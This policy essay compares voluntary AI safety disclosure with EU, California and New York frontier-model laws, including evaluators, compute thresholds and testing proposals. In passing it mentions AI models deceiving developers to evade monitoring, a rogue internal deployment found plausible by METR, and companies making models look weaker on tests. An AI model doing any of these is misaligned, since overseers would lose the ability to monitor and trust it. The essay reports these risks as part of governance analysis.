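The best argument for voluntary disclosure is its speed. Anthropic published its loss curve twelve days after OpenAI did. A legislature would have needed far longer to decide that pretraining loss was worth reporting, and might have required a figure that companies could not compare. Companies also know which internal measurements are informative and can change a measure that proves misleading. The exchange on loss exposed several weaknesses of the measure before anyone had written it into a rule.

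A company that volunteers information chooses what to reveal. OpenAI published a record of rapid progress, and Anthropic published an argument against using the same measure as the main limit. Both disclosures are useful, but neither company had to report anything it preferred to hide. Openness also gives silent competitors an advantage, as Pachocki acknowledged when he wrote that the figures give them a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

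Companies can also let voluntary promises lapse when they become inconvenient. For example, Google released safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and Tom's Guide reported in 2025 that xAI had missed its deadline for a promised safety report.

Some of the critics run AI companies. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, while continuing smaller research projects. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei argued that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law can make every company comply. Anthropic may benefit from rules that bind its competitors, but its delay illustrates the limits of voluntary measures. The company decided how long to wait and what research to continue, and it will judge in January whether it has made enough progress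 to resume.

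## Influence on disclosure laws

The European Union and California now require developers of the most powerful models to report on safety, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Companies risk a fine if they ignore these legal duties, unlike voluntary promises, which they can drop. Outside evaluators have some role under all three sets of rules, but companies are expected to use them only under the European rules.

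### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk with amendments up to 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

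The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines.

Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show this in some other way. Signatories must write a "Model Report" before they release a model. The report must justify the claim that the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also give the results of the relevant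 tests, explain how the company ran and scored them, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full report by the release date. The company can redact only what national security law requires. The office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version immediately. According to the copy of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office therefore gets far more new information from the code than outside trackers do.

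California's law, SB 53, relies more on publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

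New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles the Californian law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires large developers to file a statement identifying their main owners. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can consider further reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more information without passing another law.

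| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Start date | 2 August 2025; enforceable a year later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Public documents | Summaries, where necessary | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports |
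| Outside evaluation | Expected, with exceptions | Company reports how far it used outsiders | Company reports how far it used outsiders |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that qualifies as a large developer, so bad publicity may deter these companies more than the fine does.

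The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. The European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involved their model. In California, a cyberattack by a model counts only if it causes catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) or meets another of the law's tests. One such test covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in fits the European category well, but lawyers could argue about whether it was reportable in California because it happened during a safety test.

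The state laws also require large developers to assess the risks from models they use internally. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, developers must send the state a summary of these assessments. The public can't see the summaries, because both laws exempt them from public records requests. METR has asked for more public evidence on internal use, which these laws don't provide.

Companies can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security from the documents they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its acceleration study similarly allowed METR to tell readers that evidence was missing. But under the state laws, the company itself describes what is missing, and it has less reason than an evaluator to admit that the missing evidence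 matters.

### Where outside evaluators come in

A company that follows the European code must have qualified outsiders evaluate its model, with two exceptions. It can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and found no qualified ones, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

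The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. This leaves unclear whether an evaluator that charges the company a fee qualifies. A single payment may not make an evaluator dependent, but getting half its income from the company probably does.

The code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They suggest three levels of access to clarify what the code expects. For a minor update, evaluators might only send questions to the model and read its answers. For a big jump in capability, they would also see some of the model's internal workings and receive substantial information about the model. At the deepest level, they could inspect the whole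 model and train it further, which might suit a release decision that depends on their results.

The code also bars companies from retaliating against evaluators who publish unwelcome findings, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions, including following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This protection is close to the "safe harbour" that some researchers have called for, though it binds only companies that sign the code.

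Neither state requires developers to use outside evaluators. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and state in its transparency reports how far they were involved. A developer that used none can say so. But if its framework promises outside tests, it breaks the law by skipping them. It can still weaken the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

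Benchmarks also have a legal function in Europe. To show that a model is "similarly safe", a company must compare the model's scores with the earlier model's on suitable benchmarks. A model is also exempt from the code's security rules if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download. The best open-weight model scored 152 on Epoch AI's index in mid-2026, so a company with a model at 145 might claim this exemption. The code's passages on this exemption don't specify an index or a minimum gap, which leaves room for dispute over models with similar scores.

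The Commission has started to use its new powers. In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one group of requests covered security, monitoring and independent external evaluations. The office sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August.)

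The Commission is building secure environments in which it can test the most advanced models itself, so that it doesn't have to rely only on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Staffing may be the main constraint, since an office with too few people could collect detailed model reports but check very few of them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

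### Documented influence on the laws

Independent evaluators appear to have influenced disclosure laws most clearly through the companies' safety frameworks. In 2023, Anthropic credited METR with originating the approach behind its first framework. Two years later, California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that some developers did not report consistently or fully enough. The law made the frameworks compulsory for large developers. New York's legislature gave almost the same reason for its own law. METR's idea therefore probably reached both laws through the companies, although neither law names METR.

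SB 53 also cites the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged Senator Scott Wiener to include similar provisions in SB 53. Rishi Bommasani, who helped create Stanford's transparency index, was one of the report's lead writers. His role is good evidence that policymakers heard from the index's creators, but weaker evidence that its scores changed any part of the law.

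The European code names one outside organisation, RAND. It asks companies to explain how far their security measures match relevant guidance, and gives RAND's report on protecting model weights as an example. METR also has a contract with the AI Office covering methods for assessing loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory to the code must consider, and Epoch AI held paid consultations with the office in 2025. These contracts show that officials wanted the organisations' expertise, but not which advice officials followed.

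Neither Article 51 of the EU AI Act nor the recital that explains it attributes the 10^25 FLOP threshold to Epoch AI, and the 2025 consultations came after the Act was already law. People may still assume that Epoch AI's data determined the legal thresholds, because commentators often mention the two together. For example, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) cites Epoch AI to show that several flagship models had passed 10^25 FLOP, but this shows only how the threshold applied after the EU had set it.

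California's number also has an earlier source in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which set the same threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" in the same words. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to exceed that level was Grok-3, released in February 2025. The order's drafters may have looked at Epoch AI's data on smaller models, but the order does not cite it.

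Laws have also influenced evaluators. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, draws mainly on the European code, but also on SB 53 and METR's own comparison of frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out the code's requirements for outside evaluators alongside eight companies' practices. METR's work contributed to frameworks that legislators later required, and METR then used the legal requirements to write a better template. Because influence has run in both directions, similar wording in a law and an evaluator's document is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

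### Forecasts of how many models the laws will cover

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For each year, it first estimated the compute of the largest training run from spending on chips, their performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models' compute would be distributed below that maximum roughly as it has been since 2010, adjusting for how many models cluster near the top. It also estimated the total number of new models and used this to calculate how many would exceed the threshold.

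The count rises quickly because a fixed threshold becomes a smaller share of the largest training run each year, as an invented example shows. Suppose the largest run uses 2×10^27 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 5% of it. If developers release 60 notable models that year and 15% of them exceed the threshold, the law covers nine new models. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's central scenario, the largest run would be 4.6 times as large a year later, and developers would release 71 notable models. The threshold would then be only about 1% of the largest run. If 30% of the new models exceed it, the law covers 21 of them, more than twice as many as the year before, although the total number of new models has grown by only 18%.

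Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528 models, with 235 in the middle. In the lowest, spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion. In the highest, it reaches about $1 trillion and many more developers train models close to the largest size. The researchers lowered their spending assumptions in the middle and highest scenarios because the original versions needed an unrealistic amount of electricity. The projection leaves out models that aren't notable and doesn't count later versions of the same base model separately, so a law that covers either would apply to more models than projected.

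*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that 103 to 306 foundation models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Raising the European threshold tenfold would therefore only roughly halve the number of models it covers by then. It would also be a temporary solution, because training compute across the industry will grow tenfold in about 18 months if the largest runs grow 4.6-fold each year and other models keep pace.

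Such forecasts have been cited in the European debate. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, citing "estimates" without naming a source. The forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI matches their warning, but others might too. The experts had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider criteria other than compute.

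The number of models a law covers is an imperfect guide to the work it creates. A regulator would struggle with 200 models from 100 companies but could probably handle 200 from ten, especially since the European code lets a company cover several closely related models in one report. Forecasts of how many companies a threshold will cover would therefore be more useful to regulators than forecasts of the number of models alone.

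Recent evidence also suggests that the projections could be too high at 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than that to train, which shows that frontier companies don't always put their extra computing power into larger training runs. This doesn't refute the forecasts, because they cover the whole industry.

### What a compute threshold misses

Anthropic's disclosure also reveals a gap in the state laws. If Anthropic counted compute as the laws do, most of its 2026 models are not "frontier models" under California's SB 53, so the law doesn't require transparency reports for them. Anthropic has published system cards for models such as Claude Mythos Preview anyway, but under SB 53 another company in the same position could publish nothing about a very capable model.

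The gap widens as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7×10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after about 15 months. Even at a threefold yearly gain, it would take less than 10^25 in just over two years. A fixed threshold would still cover new frontier models if their compute kept growing, but it would miss models trained with less compute that had abilities regulators worried about a year or two earlier.

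Distillation makes the legal definitions harder to apply. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 6 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2×10^24 FLOP. Generating those tokens with a teacher model of 500 billion active parameters took another 6×10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.3×10^25, so the model exceeds the European threshold only if the teacher's compute counts. The recital on the threshold includes synthetic data generation in the total. The state laws mention the original training run and later changes to the model, but not the compute another model used to generate its training data. The company may not know that figure if it bought the text from a competitor that keeps its model's size secret.

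Reinforcement learning is easier to fit into the definitions. Both states count it explicitly, and the European threshold applies to cumulative training compute. But a model's legal status can change as its developer keeps training it. A model pretrained with 9×10^25 FLOP is below the states' threshold until reinforcement learning adds more than 10^25. Outsiders can rarely see when that happens. Thresholds on training compute don't cover the computation a model uses to answer a question, even though longer reasoning can make the same model much more capable.

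The threshold may also cover models that pose little new risk. Grok 4's estimated training compute is already 50 times the European threshold. Recital 111, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for the threshold to change with the technology and for the AI Office to consult scientists, industry and civil society. Article 51 allows the Commission to change the threshold, but the threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026.

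Despite these faults, compute is hard to replace because a company can usually calculate it before training begins, so it knows early whether it will need to prepare a safety report. The company also can't lower the number by making its model perform badly on a test.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

European law already allows a threshold based on capability, because a model can qualify through benchmarks and other indicators regardless of its compute. Capability is the closest measure of what the law is meant to control, but test results depend heavily on how the test is run. If the legal threshold were 80% on ARC-AGI-3, the choice of setup would decide whether the law applied to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in the other. Companies usually want their models to score well, but a capability threshold would give them a reason to make their models look weaker.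 They would also learn of their duties late, because nobody can test a model before training it.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original version of New York's law covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Under a spending threshold, the same training run can lose coverage as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of computing falls by 30% a year, a run that costs $140 million now will cost $98 million next year and fall below the threshold. This keeps the law focused on the biggest spenders, but it would exempt a dangerous model just when more people could afford to build one. Outsiders also find it hard to check what a company spent on a single model. The final law uses California's definition instead.

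A threshold based on the company, such as annual revenue, is easier to check and suits duties that don't concern a single model, such as protecting whistleblowers or controlling internal use. On its own, it would cover any large business with an ordinary chatbot, so both states combine it with compute. But under this combined test, a start-up with $400 million in revenue and billions from investors could train the largest model in the world and have to publish only basic facts about it.

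The threshold could also rise as frontier models use more compute. If a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, it would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a company's duties would depend on its competitors' training runs, which are often secret. For example, if the largest known run is 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold appears to be 5×10^25 FLOP. If a competitor has secretly completed a run of 2×10^27 FLOP, the true threshold is 2×10^26 FLOP, and many companies would be preparing reports that the law didn't require.

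The most workable arrangement is probably to use compute to decide which companies must answer questions, and capability tests to decide how strict their duties should be. The European law allows for something like this, since the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. The criteria for designation in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include compute inferred from a training run's estimated cost, duration or energy use. Epoch AI makes such estimates, so its methods could help the AI Office identify a model whose developer had disclosed nothing.

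California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. A definition based on training compute does well on the first test but badly on the second, because outside estimates are so uncertain for the most secretive companies. It would do well on both if companies had to publish their training compute.

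### Proposals for compulsory testing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would go well beyond current US law. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

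This plan would give measurements much more legal weight. Somebody would have to decide when a new model is "much stronger" than the last. If the law set the threshold at five points on Epoch AI's index, the leading models would cross it roughly every four months at the recent pace. But a leading model's score can easily be three points too high or too low, so this error could determine whether a company had to wait. A regulator would need several kinds of evidence, and companies would have good reason to contest each one.

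The plan would also need enough evaluators. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about 27 person-weeks. If the law required ten companies to each undergo three studies of that size a year, the work would take about 810 person-weeks, or roughly 18 people working full time. The industry could easily afford that many people, but few organisations have both the skill to do such studies and the trust of several competing companies.

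On 16 October, a month before Amodei's essay, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court.

The advocates' second point is strong. METR's finding that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment is a serious warning, but a court would probably not treat it as proof of an imminent catastrophe. Under such a rule, an evaluator could do its job well and still give the government no grounds to act. The lack of licences is harder to judge. Licensing could keep out incompetent or compliant evaluators, but it could also exclude new ones and leave the work to a few organisations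 the companies already know.

The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Depending on the wording, it could have removed duties that California already enforces and New York is about to introduce, as well as the compulsory audits Illinois plans for 2028. Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A federal law would spare companies from following several sets of rules, but one weaker than the laws it replaced could leave the public with less information.

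Opponents of regulation have a different objection. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that a leading company wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford. It has some merit, because a thorough assessment costs about the same whatever the size of the company. A $5 million assessment would take 1% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, but only 0.01% if it earns $50 billion.

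A revenue threshold like those in California and New York would protect the smallest developers, and lawmakers could make larger companies pay into a common fund for other developers' assessments. The plan would also restrict Anthropic's own training, and a company interested only in blocking competitors would be unlikely to propose such a restriction. The risk of capture would be greater if the leading companies could choose which evaluators the law recognised, or write the tests that their competitors had to pass.
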